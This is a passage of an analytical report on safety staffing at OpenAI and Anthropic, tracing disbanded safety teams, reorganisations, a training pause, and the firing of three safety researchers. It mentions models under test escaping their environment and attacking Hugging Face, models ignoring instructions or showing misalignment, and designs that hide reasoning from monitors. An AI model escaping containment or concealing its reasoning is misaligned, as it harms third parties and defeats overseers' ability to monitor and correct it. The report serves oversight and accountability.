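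Less than a year later, Kahn (2024) reported in the *Fortune* article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that Superalignment's allocation had never come close to 20%, according to six people familiar with the team. OpenAI reviewed its computing budgets every quarter, and between reviews researchers could request more capacity on graphics processing units, the chips that train and run AI models. Kahn's sources said senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. One source said the shortage blocked the team's more ambitious ideas, although the team published experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

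The sources were anonymous, and some may have had grievances, but Leike said much the same under his own name. It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise. One source told Kahn that the company never explained how it would calculate the 20%. The source offered three possible readings, which differ most in the early years. The percentages below are shares of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

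| Reading of the promise | Due in each of years 1 to 3 | Due in year 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20% | 20% |
| 5% every year | 5% | 5% |
| Mostly at the end | 1% or 2% | 14% to 17% (calculated) |

The team lasted about ten and a half months, so only the first year's share came due. If OpenAI meant 20% every year, it clearly fell short. If it meant 5% a year, it might have kept its promise without giving the team anything close to 20%. If it meant to deliver most of the computing power at the end, it owed very little before July 2026. Kahn's sources therefore make a strong case that the team had too little for its work, but a weaker case that OpenAI broke the promise on every reading. However, the opening lines mention four years only as the deadline for solving the problem, so people who read no further would have expected far more than 1% or 2%. Those people may have included researchers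 deciding whether to apply to the team.

The promise was fixed to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it would also have shrunk in relative terms as the company grew. If OpenAI's total had doubled every year, for instance, a fifth of the 2023 amount would have been a tenth of the total after one year and 2.5% after three. A company can make a fixed promise like this in good faith, but it becomes easier to keep as the company grows.

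Kahn's sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days. Sutskever had voted for the dismissal but soon said he regretted it. Another source said the team had been short of computing power from the start. Both accounts could be right, but if the shortage began in the summer or early autumn of 2023, the board dispute cannot have caused it.

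### Three teams for three distances

By the end of 2023 OpenAI had divided its work on model safety among three teams, mostly by how far ahead each one looked. Safety Systems dealt with models already in use, such as those behind ChatGPT. Preparedness, created a few months after Superalignment, assessed whether the company's newest models could cause severe harm, for example by helping someone build a weapon. Superalignment worked on systems that did not exist yet. The July announcement had described Superalignment's work as an addition to OpenAI's existing work on the safety of current models, misuse, bias and users' overreliance on AI.

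Separating long-term research from work with a launch date helps keep urgent problems from crowding out distant ones. But it also means that no product manager needs the long-term team's results this quarter, whereas a team like Safety Systems can point to a launch that would go badly without it. Superalignment had to rely on senior people who believed in its purpose, and Kahn's sources said that Sutskever was the only member with enough influence to argue successfully for its share of computing power. He never returned to work after November 2023. The same sources said he played no part in directing the team, although other reports said he still led it remotely. Leike then in effect ran it alone for about six months.

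In May 2024, OpenAI disbanded Superalignment, its main group for long-term safety research. The Safety Systems and Preparedness teams remained, with staff working on the safety of the models OpenAI was selling.

### May 2024

Sutskever announced his departure on Tuesday 14 May. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2024), he said he was confident OpenAI would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial", praised its leaders and said he was leaving for a project that was personally meaningful to him. A farewell statement is weak evidence of what its author thinks, particularly here, since Sutskever had tried to remove the chief executive six months earlier. But he did not give safety as his reason for leaving, so listing his resignation as a protest is guesswork.

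Leike resigned in the same week and explained why on X on Friday 17 May, writing that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get the computing power for its research. Goldman (2024) quotes the end of his posts, where he told OpenAI's employees that he believed they could bring about the cultural change the company needed and that he was counting on them.

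After the resignations, the company told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Gizmodo (2024) relayed *Wired*'s report that OpenAI would absorb the team's work into its other research, and that John Schulman, another cofounder, would lead research on the risks of more powerful models. Some of those who stayed were able to continue similar projects in their new teams, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left OpenAI in April. Schulman had also left by late August.

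#### OpenAI's reply

Altman replied to Leike the same Friday, writing that Leike was "right we have a lot more to do" and that OpenAI was committed to doing it, according to Silicon UK's *Former OpenAI Executive Raises Safety Concerns* (2024). On Saturday Greg Brockman, the company's president, posted a longer statement from himself and Altman. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reports that they conceded that making a new technology safe for the first time is hard. In a passage quoted by Business Insider, they said that they did not yet know when OpenAI would reach its "safety bar for releases" and that it was fine if this delayed a release.

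Altman and Brockman argued mainly for learning from real systems. They wanted "a very tight feedback loop", rigorous testing, strong security and, according to Quartz, safety research aimed at several timescales. Kahn read this as a move towards testing the models under development and away from theoretical work on how to make future ones safe. That fairly describes the change in emphasis, but Superalignment had not been a theoretical group. When OpenAI announced the team, it proposed to study that problem on existing models, and the team's best-known result came from experiments. Altman and Brockman's argument explains why OpenAI would want more testing, but not why it ended a team that ran tests, unless the real objection was that the team's subject was too far in the future.

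Commentators outside OpenAI offered other explanations. The Decoder described a theory that managers no longer saw AGI as close and so cut the team's resources. It noted, however, that Schulman, whom OpenAI chose to succeed Leike, expected AGI fairly soon. A company that no longer expected AGI soon would have been unlikely to pick him. The Decoder also quoted Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who thought that groups convinced of a looming evil grow more extreme until the organisation funding them marginalises them. His account is harder to rule out, but he worked for a competitor and had long dismissed the danger the team was studying.

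On 28 May OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee to advise the board. Fortune (2024) reported that the committee's first task was to spend 90 days evaluating and developing the company's safeguards. It would then give the board its recommendations, and OpenAI would publish an update on the ones it adopted. OpenAI also disclosed in the announcement that it was training its next frontier model. The committee could advise on critical decisions in every OpenAI project, which Superalignment could not do. But the committee would be reviewing procedures, while Superalignment had been trying to work out how to control a superintelligent system, for which no procedure existed.

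### Kokotajlo's count

Kokotajlo gave the only public estimate of how many AGI safety staff OpenAI lost in this period. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), an interview published in late August, he said that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety were left, a loss of about 14 people, or 47%, in a matter of months. He said the departures were not coordinated and that people were "individually giving up".

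Kokotajlo did not explain how he had counted, beyond saying that the 30 had worked on issues related to AGI safety. He had left in April, so he could not have checked a staff list in August, though he still had friends at the company. The names in the article give some support to his total. Besides Sutskever and Leike, Goldman lists eight people who had left: Schulman, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu, Jonathan Uesato, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda and Todor Markov. Kokotajlo and William Saunders, a former colleague who had joined him in writing to a California state senator about an AI safety bill, bring the number to 12. If all 12 were among the original 30, only about two of the 14 departures are unnamed.

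The starting figure is less certain. According to Kahn, Superalignment still had about 25 members after its leaders resigned. With Sutskever and Leike, that makes about 27, and if Kokotajlo's 30 included them all, only about three worked elsewhere in the company. But Preparedness and AGI Readiness also did work that many would call AGI safety, and Kokotajlo himself was a governance researcher. He was probably counting a fairly narrow group or leaving out some members of Superalignment. Under a broader definition, the same departures would be a smaller share of the safety staff.

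His figure of 16 also covers only those who remained from a particular group of 30. It is not a count of OpenAI's AGI safety staff in August, because it leaves out any researchers hired in the meantime. Press accounts that describe OpenAI's safety staff falling from 30 to 16 therefore go a little further than he did. Losing almost half of an experienced group within months is still serious, because new hires take time to learn the work and the people who would have taught them had gone.

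OpenAI did not at first respond to Goldman. A day after publication she added a statement from a spokesperson, who said the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems", believed in its scientific approach to risk and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. The statement included no staff number, and the company has not provided one since. OpenAI could have quickly corrected a mistaken estimate from its own records, though it may have had other reasons for not doing so, such as a general policy of not discussing staff.

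Kokotajlo was more confident about the number than about the motives. He said he could not speak for everyone who had resigned, but suspected that many shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it. He described a "chilling effect" on employees who wanted to publish research about the risks, and said the communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what they could publish. He also thought that the people concerned with AGI safety had lost influence after the board crisis, when three directors who focused on the subject left.

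Those who resigned had a strong reason to keep quiet. Kahn reports that OpenAI made departing employees sign agreements that let it take back their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned, if they criticised the company in public. Anyone who refused to sign would also lose the equity. After the news site Vox reported the terms, Altman said that he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that it was changing its paperwork. Given these terms, a former employee's silence is not good evidence that they were content. The terms are not evidence of discontent either, and some of the researchers may have left for better offers.

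Some people do not see the departures as a loss to the public. Goldman notes that the AI researchers Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li, like LeCun, think the danger from AGI is overhyped and the technology is decades away. If they are right, OpenAI could give up much of this work with little harm. But Goldman also points out that some of the best methods for making existing chatbots safer, such as stopping them from writing malware, came from AGI safety researchers, so their departure could affect ordinary users well before anybody builds AGI.

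### AGI Readiness

AGI Readiness worked on policy and preparation, while Superalignment had done technical research. Miles Brundage had been at OpenAI for more than six years and led the Policy Research team before this one. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he credits Policy Research and AGI Readiness with starting the company's external red teaming programme. They also drove its first few system cards, which report a model's risks and how the company tested it, and published research on subjects such as regulation and the societal effects of language models. As senior adviser for AGI readiness, he told executives and the board what he thought OpenAI still needed to do. He distinguished OpenAI's readiness to handle increasingly powerful AI from the world's readiness to manage it, which included regulating companies like OpenAI.

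#### Why Brundage left

Brundage announced his resignation on 23 October 2024 and gave three reasons, without ranking them. The first was that he could no longer do or publish all the research he thought important. He said OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that the constraints had become too much. Kokotajlo had also complained about limits on publishing, but Brundage's criticism was much milder. He thought it reasonable for a company to have some limits and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's rules.

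His second reason was independence. He thought it was hard to be impartial about an organisation while working there every day, and said people were right to question policy ideas from an industry with a financial stake in them. His third reason was that he had done much of what he set out to do. He had told OpenAI's leaders a good deal about the gaps he saw, and thought he could do more for the world's readiness from outside.

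The press picked up his judgement that neither OpenAI, nor any other frontier developer, nor the world was ready for AGI. He added that OpenAI's leaders would not find this controversial, and that whether the company was on track to be ready in time was a separate question. On that question he offered several considerations, including that recent additions to the board were steps in the right direction.

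Much of the post is friendly to OpenAI. Brundage called his position essentially his dream job, recommended the company to most people who might want to work there, especially on safety, and said he was excited to see it invest more in safety culture and processes. OpenAI had offered his next project funding, credits for using its models and early access to new ones, and had promised not to review his work before publication. He had not decided whether to accept, because doing so might compromise his independence or appear to.

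He was probably sincere, though he also had reasons to be tactful. He thanked Altman and several other OpenAI staff in the acknowledgements for comments on drafts, and the offer of support was still open. The post is good evidence that he left on decent terms and for several reasons. It is weaker evidence about how OpenAI treated the team's advice, since he does not say which of the gaps he described were later closed by the company.

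#### Where the team went

The team's economic researchers, led by Pamela Mishkin, had been a sub-team of AGI Readiness until shortly before they moved as a group to Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's newly appointed chief economist. The move may have been an improvement, because a chief economist is likely to have more money and influence for such research than a policy adviser. A possible drawback is that his office would have less reason to connect studies of how AI affects jobs to the question of whether the company was ready for AGI.

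Quartz reported that OpenAI would reassign the other members to various teams. Brundage was arranging to hand some of their projects to Josh Achiam, who was building a group called Mission Alignment. OpenAI later disbanded that group too, as *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* reports. Handing over projects keeps some of the work going, but it does not replace the team's advice to the board unless someone takes on that job too. In his post, Brundage names no successor and gives no reason for OpenAI's decision to close the team.

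### Resignations and decisions

Most of the people OpenAI lost in this period resigned. Kokotajlo's estimate implies about 14 departures by late August, and Brundage left in October. Disbanding the teams did not itself shrink the payroll. OpenAI could have reported about the same number of safety staff the week before and the week after it disbanded Superalignment, as long as it kept counting the 25 people it had reassigned.

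Management decided to end the teams. In May 2024 OpenAI could have kept the Superalignment team, because Schulman, a senior researcher, was ready to take over Leike's role and lead its roughly 25 people. By closing it, OpenAI gave up the group that had a four-year deadline and the clearest public claim to a share of its computing power. The evidence is weaker for AGI Readiness, because Brundage's own work for the board was partly finished and the size of his team is not public. But the team's remaining members had projects worth transferring, which suggests that there was still work to do.

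The two kinds of loss are connected, because decisions about resources and structure gave people reasons to resign. Leike left after managers had spent months refusing his team computing power. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AGI Readiness, left after OpenAI closed her team. In May 2026, she testified about the closure as a witness for Elon Musk, who was suing Altman and OpenAI for allegedly abandoning the company's charitable mission. According to Piedmont Exedra, she said that team members could look for other jobs at OpenAI, but that she saw none that would let her focus on the work she wanted to do. The article also says she dated the end of Superalignment to late 2024, which conflicts with news coverage from May 2024, so her recollection or the article may be unreliable on details.

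Brundage had written that OpenAI would distribute the team's members among other teams. By Campbell's account, they had to find places for themselves, and she did not find one. OpenAI would presumably record her departure as a resignation, although she might well have stayed if the company had kept her team.

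## OpenAI, 2026: Mission Alignment, safety merged into research, and Preparedness

Mission Alignment, which Miles Brundage had planned to give some of AGI Readiness's projects, lasted until early 2026. That July, OpenAI placed its safety teams under the vice president of research. In August, it disclosed that it had paused part of its training for safety reasons. It also denied a *Financial Times* report that it had disbanded Preparedness, its team for assessing severe risks. Around the start of October, it dismissed three safety researchers.

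### Mission Alignment

Sam Altman announced the Mission Alignment team, headed by Joshua Achiam, on 25 September 2024, the same day Mira Murati said she was leaving. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had moved the team's seven members elsewhere in the preceding weeks and that Achiam would become "chief futurist". A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the members were doing similar work in their new roles but could not say which teams they had joined, and attributed the change to routine reorganisation.

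Reports differ on what the seven had been doing. According to Platformer, OpenAI created the team to promote its mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. TechCrunch's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* described it as OpenAI's internal unit for alignment. But Ftrain, which links to the same article, quotes a different opening, in which the team's purpose was to communicate the mission to the public and to OpenAI's employees. TechCrunch probably corrected the article, though the two copies do not show which opening came first.

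The evidence favours Platformer's account. TechCrunch took its description from OpenAI's Alignment Research blog and a job advertisement for the Alignment team, and the passages it quotes do not mention Mission Alignment. OpenAI also had a separate head of alignment, Mia Glaese, when it reorganised its safety teams that July, so alignment research had evidently continued without Achiam's group. Mission Alignment probably did more than publicity, though. Achiam had spent nine years at OpenAI researching safety, and Brundage is unlikely to have passed policy projects to a team that only wrote about the company's goals.

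How much OpenAI lost depends on whether the team's seven members did alignment research or explained the company's mission to their colleagues. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, estimated in 2024 that about 16 people remained from an earlier group of AGI safety staff. Seven alignment researchers would be a large number by comparison, and scattering them could end experiments that needed the whole group. If they explained the mission, they might do that about as well from seven different teams, and many counts of safety staff would never have included them. Gizmodo wrote that Mission Alignment seemed to be the successor to Superalignment, which would make February 2026 a second retreat from the same research. On Platformer's account, the two teams had little in common besides the word "alignment" in their names.

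Achiam's new job was to study how the world would change in response to AI, together with Jason Pruet, a physicist on OpenAI's technical staff. TechCrunch could not determine whether Achiam would have a team. He resigned in early July, after about five months in the job.

### Safety teams under the research chief

Within days Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told staff that he was leaving as well. Zeff broke the story for *Wired* on 10 July and had seen a memo from Mark Chen, the chief research officer, about a reorganisation that preceded the departure. The safety teams would report to Glaese, whose title changed from vice president of research and head of alignment to vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at OpenAI, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese.

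Heidecke had joined in 2021 as a safety analyst and had run safety systems since 2024. His work included the evaluations that test models for dangerous capabilities, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). Stan also writes that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead once before in the previous two years. Zeff gives no reason for Heidecke's departure.

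Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them at much shorter intervals, and that as a result "we have bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before." In a statement to Zeff, he added that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

This is a reasonable diagnosis. A safety team that first sees a nearly finished model can delay or patch it, but a researcher who is present during training can change what the model learns. Rohin Shah's team at Google DeepMind had similar trouble getting its work into Gemini. OpenAI also had a recent example in GPT-5.6, launched the week of the memo, which OpenAI said showed concerning forms of misaligned behaviour compared with earlier models.

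The objection concerns independence. The newsletter aidatumpoint, in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, points out that the safety teams report to Glaese, who reports to Chen. If Jain thinks a model needs another month of tests, the first two people she has to persuade both oversee research that the tests would delay. In the passages of the memo that Zeff quotes, Chen also treats the faster pace as something safety staff must adapt to, and does not raise the possibility that they might slow it down.

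However, Glaese had led alignment before the merger, so OpenAI put someone from their own field in charge of the safety teams. She and Chen also work on the research side of the company. Greg Brockman ran the product business separately and permanently took over ChatGPT that same week, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). The merger therefore moved the safety teams closer to the people who train models rather than to the product business.

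OpenAI also has a separate process for serious risks. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for models that could cause severe harm, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. On paper, Glaese and Chen can't decide the most dangerous cases between themselves. But the advisory group consists of OpenAI leaders, and other leaders can overrule it.

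Outsiders can't tell how much independence safety lost in the merger, because Zeff does not say who Heidecke reported to before it. The merger added a layer of management if he already reported to Chen, but moved safety much further down the reporting chain if he reported to Altman.

Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams, left in July, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, had left by mid-August after less than a year, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). With Achiam and Heidecke, that makes four senior departures in about six weeks. Sales and operations executives were also leaving as OpenAI prepared to go public, and one source told Axios that insiders thought the company was removing underperforming leaders and should have done so long before. It is unclear whether the source meant the safety staff too. Axios also cited a *Wired* report that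 the teams overseeing alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models were in a messy reorganisation.

### Was Preparedness disbanded?

OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026 to run Preparedness. In mid-August the *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July. Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* reports that this came days after OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their controlled environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Chen's memo predates that disclosure, so the merger, at least, was not a response to it.

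OpenAI rejected the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, and gave the same statement to ETV Bharat (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain, "our head of safety". Jain had held the job on an interim basis in July.

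According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the *Financial Times* and OpenAI described much the same division of the team's work, and this division is not in dispute. The *Financial Times* reported that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work by subject, with separate owners for biology and cyber. OpenAI added a third subject, self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build better AI. Nobody appears to have lost a job. Scandinaro stayed and now works on the implications of self-improving AI, so he may be the third of the leaders OpenAI mentioned, although the company did not name them.

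The report and OpenAI disagree about whether a unit called Preparedness still exists. A company can disband a team and keep all its members, so OpenAI can't refute the report by showing that the work continues, which is all the spokesperson's second sentence shows. The first sentence is a flat denial, and it would be true if, for example, Jain now runs Preparedness herself with three deputies. The Next Web, citing Engadget, also reports that OpenAI called the change streamlining. If so, the company accepts that it changed something but objects to the word "disbanded".

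Neither side's reporting is complete. The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its story by 18 August, but The Next Web admitted that it had published its own article without asking OpenAI for comment. Several kinds of evidence would settle the matter:

- **A staff list.** Organisation charts from June and August would show whether the same people still form one group.
- **A head.** Scandinaro has a narrower brief now, and OpenAI has not announced a successor. A team whose only manager also runs the rest of safety systems is close to being a label.
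- **The leaders' place in the company.** The *Financial Times* put them inside existing teams, and OpenAI has them reporting to Jain. Both can be true only if the existing teams are her own, or if the leaders have two managers.
- **Authorship of risk assessments.** It matters whether one group still compares a model's dangers across all three subjects before the Safety Advisory Group meets, or whether three groups each send their own findings.

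OpenAI has no duty to publish the internal records that would answer these questions quickly, but a court might obtain some. California sued the company in November 2026, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that its internal culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The allegation covers much more than one team, so the case may not bring out the organisation charts.

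The dispute matters because a team that sees all the test results can notice dangerous combinations. A model that is fairly good at both breaking into computers and improving its successors may be more dangerous than one would expect from either score alone, and three specialists who each look at one score could miss that. Jain can combine their findings, but she has many other things to do.

The Next Web also gives the case for the new arrangement. A central risk team can become a place where colleagues file warnings and forget them, and its members often aren't the people closest to the models. Analysts who work beside the engineers may see problems sooner. The article also raises the concern that, with the team gone, nobody is clearly responsible for deciding when a model has become too dangerous. That concern is somewhat overstated, because the framework had always given the decision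 to the company's leadership, on the advisory group's recommendation. But Preparedness supplied the evidence, and weaker evidence would lead to worse decisions even if the same people made them.

### The August pause

OpenAI did act on a warning soon after the team's reported end. On 7 August it said it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI describes a model at that level as able to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, as its framework required.

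Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a broader pause. For two weeks the company had stopped reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. A significant number of Astra workloads also remained paused until staff could move them to more secure systems, and OpenAI said safety and alignment work would move first. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, writes that the company had never before paused parts of its development over safety concerns. Other research and customer product work continued.

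The pause is good evidence that warnings still reached people who could act on them. It is weaker evidence that the new arrangement works, because OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra only about a week after the reported change, so staff must have done much of the testing while Preparedness was, by all accounts, intact. OpenAI has also not said who made the decision. The company was under unusual scrutiny, including a letter from House Democrats about rogue agents, and would have found it hard to carry on as before.

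OpenAI's later decision to cancel the release of another model, Astra 6.1, is a better test. It did so because the model was unreliable and frequently ignored instructions, Agence France-Presse reported in The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. The cancellation came by the start of October, about two months after the team reportedly ended, which was long enough for the new structure to have done most of the work. But a model that ignores instructions is also a poor product, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold it back.

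In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described how the company decides whether a model can advance from research to use by its own employees, and then to the public. Each step requires a safety review. The post says the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which suggests that some are not. If so, much depends on the staff who choose which cases to refer to the group, and on how free they feel to refer them.

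### Three dismissals

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. All three worked on AI safety and alignment teams, and two had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). By contrast, most of the safety staff who left in 2024 had resigned.

The fullest account is a *Wall Street Journal* article, carried by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. It begins with a disagreement about research. Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so people can check what they are planning. Some AI developers were discussing designs that would reason longer and write down less. Balesni and colleagues drafted a proposal for companies to agree not to build models that hide their reasoning. Balesni said he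 discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that OpenAI authorised him to talk about it with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak. Its security staff named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker, according to Balesni, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had set their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to disappear. A week later the company fired all three in simultaneous meetings. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

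The researchers say that OpenAI put nothing in writing. Their accounts of what managers told them differ from person to person.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports | Researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Mikita Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared company secrets |
| Tomek Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had let examine the Hugging Face attack | Talking to METR was his job |
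| Jasmine Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access, opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it |

OpenAI said in its first statement that the three had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". On 9 October it added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports. The company did not say what information it meant. A spokeswoman told the *Journal* that OpenAI had not approved Signal for such conversations, though this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

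OpenAI has a real interest in protecting the design of a new model, which is among a developer's most valuable secrets, and disappearing messages leave an investigator nothing to check. Anthropic, too, tells its staff not to share model architectures with outside evaluators, even though it has promised them very broad access. There is also some evidence that OpenAI was not planning to silence critics. It had put Korbak on the team that worked with METR, although he had complained internally that METR would get too little access. In September he wrote on X that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

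The researchers' case is strongest where OpenAI has been vague. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, so "the way he communicated" could refer to a leak or simply to his work. The reason Wang reports is even odder, because OpenAI's spokeswoman told the *Journal* that the company had no problem with the access itself. All three had spoken publicly about the dangers of AI in the weeks before they lost their jobs. Korbak believes OpenAI dismissed him for warning that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

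Both explanations could be true. The researchers may have broken a rule that the company enforces loosely against people who cause less trouble. A written account of what each of them disclosed would help settle the question, as would evidence about other employees who used Signal with outsiders and kept their jobs. The researchers have asked for the written account, but Balesni has said he does not expect to get it.

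The dismissals are also relevant to the objection to the July merger. OpenAI told the *Journal* that Glaese, who now runs both safety and research, had wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property during the Hugging Face inquiry. Any head of safety would have had to protect trade secrets, but Glaese was responsible both for making the investigation thorough and for the research it might expose.

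The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) describes a letter that the three sent to the board's Safety and Security Committee on 8 October. They feared that the dismissals would discourage colleagues from raising concerns, and they urged the company to keep working with outside researchers and to preserve people's ability to monitor its models. OpenAI replied that it agreed with their recommendations. Korbak later told the *Journal* that former colleagues were afraid to talk to third parties. He has an interest in making this claim, but if it is true, those colleagues are unlikely to confirm it publicly.

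### Outside assessors, and no staff figure

OpenAI does not appear to have published a safety headcount, a share of staff or a hiring target for safety in 2026. In its August post, it said it was continuing "to invest aggressively in alignment research" but gave no amount. The most specific figure in the post is that the automated systems monitoring its models use roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity they monitor. OpenAI promised Superalignment the same percentage in 2023, but of a different base, and it has not published the size of the new one. The 2026 figure describes the computing power used to run the monitors and is not a commitment.

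On 12 September Altman said that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators access like that of employees. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The assessors work inside OpenAI but do not report to its managers, which gives them more independence than employees placed in product teams, the usual meaning of "embedded" in discussions of safety staff.

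Depending on the assessment, the assessors can use unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the researchers responsible. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice.

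But Huo (2026), in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, finds the pilot much more restrictive than the employee-level access Altman promised. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but praises the choice of assessors. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord on AI that it signed in September, and did not mention Altman's earlier and stronger pledge. He hopes the pilot will lead to the full commitment. That is possible, since OpenAI calls it a first phase and says more will follow.

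Apollo says it will send six people to work at OpenAI for four months, which equals two full-time staff for a year if they do nothing else. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material from its reports, but not to remove findings simply because they are unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. These protections will help less if Korbak is right that OpenAI's staff are now afraid to talk to outsiders.

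## Anthropic: a stated share of staff in security, and outside estimates of safety staff

Anthropic has published two staffing figures, but they mainly concern security, the protection of its computers and AI models from theft and intrusion. In May 2024 it said around 8% of its employees worked in security, and in August 2026 it said it had temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Neither figure shows how many people study whether its models are safe, and OpenAI seems to have published no safety headcount in 2026. Comparisons of Anthropic with other developers therefore rely on surveys and outside estimates, which can differ severalfold depending on whom they include.

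### The 8%

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out how the company would strengthen its protections as its models became more dangerous. In 2024 the company was preparing for a level called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). Part of that standard covered protecting model weights from theft. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it.

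In May 2024, shortly before an international AI summit in Seoul, Anthropic published reflections on its first months under the policy. It wrote that preparing its security for ASL-3 had taken a surge of effort and that "around 8% of all Anthropic employees are now working on security-adjacent areas". It expected this share to "grow further" as models became more valuable to attackers.

Anthropic did not define "security-adjacent", but the surrounding passage is about guarding model weights, for example by giving employees only temporary access and requiring a second person's approval. The alignment and trust and safety teams also worked on ASL-3, but Anthropic named them separately, so the 8% probably leaves most of them out. Anyone who reads the 8% as the share of staff working on safety would underestimate that share, perhaps by a lot. Anthropic also did not say how many of the 8% worked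 on security full time.

Anthropic gave no target or date for the expected growth. Five months later, the second version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) came close to setting a target. The ASL-3 security standard required sufficient investment in security, which Anthropic expected to mean "roughly 5-10% of employees being dedicated to security and security-adjacent work". The existing 8% share was already within that range and could have fallen by more than a third without leaving it, although "dedicated to" is a stricter description than "working on".

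The policy's changelog lists no change to this line in 2025, so it presumably stood until Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does not state a share of staff in security. In it, Anthropic says it found specific lists of required controls too rigid. It now sets out its plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap as "not hard commitments but rather public goals" that it grades itself on. One goal was to launch ambitious research projects on security, and Anthropic (2026) reported in April that it had done so.

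A project goal has some advantages over a staff share, since outsiders can ask whether Anthropic finished the project, while a company could keep 8% of its staff in security and achieve little. But a share would have shown whether security was keeping pace with the company's fast growth, as Anthropic predicted in 2024 that it would. Neither the July policy nor the August post on security gives a newer figure.

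The July policy does set one staff number, a minimum of 200 employees who must receive the unredacted reports on the risks of Anthropic's models. Previously, all staff with regular clearance were to receive them, but Anthropic narrowed the group because some of the material was highly sensitive and the company was growing.

### The 150 engineers

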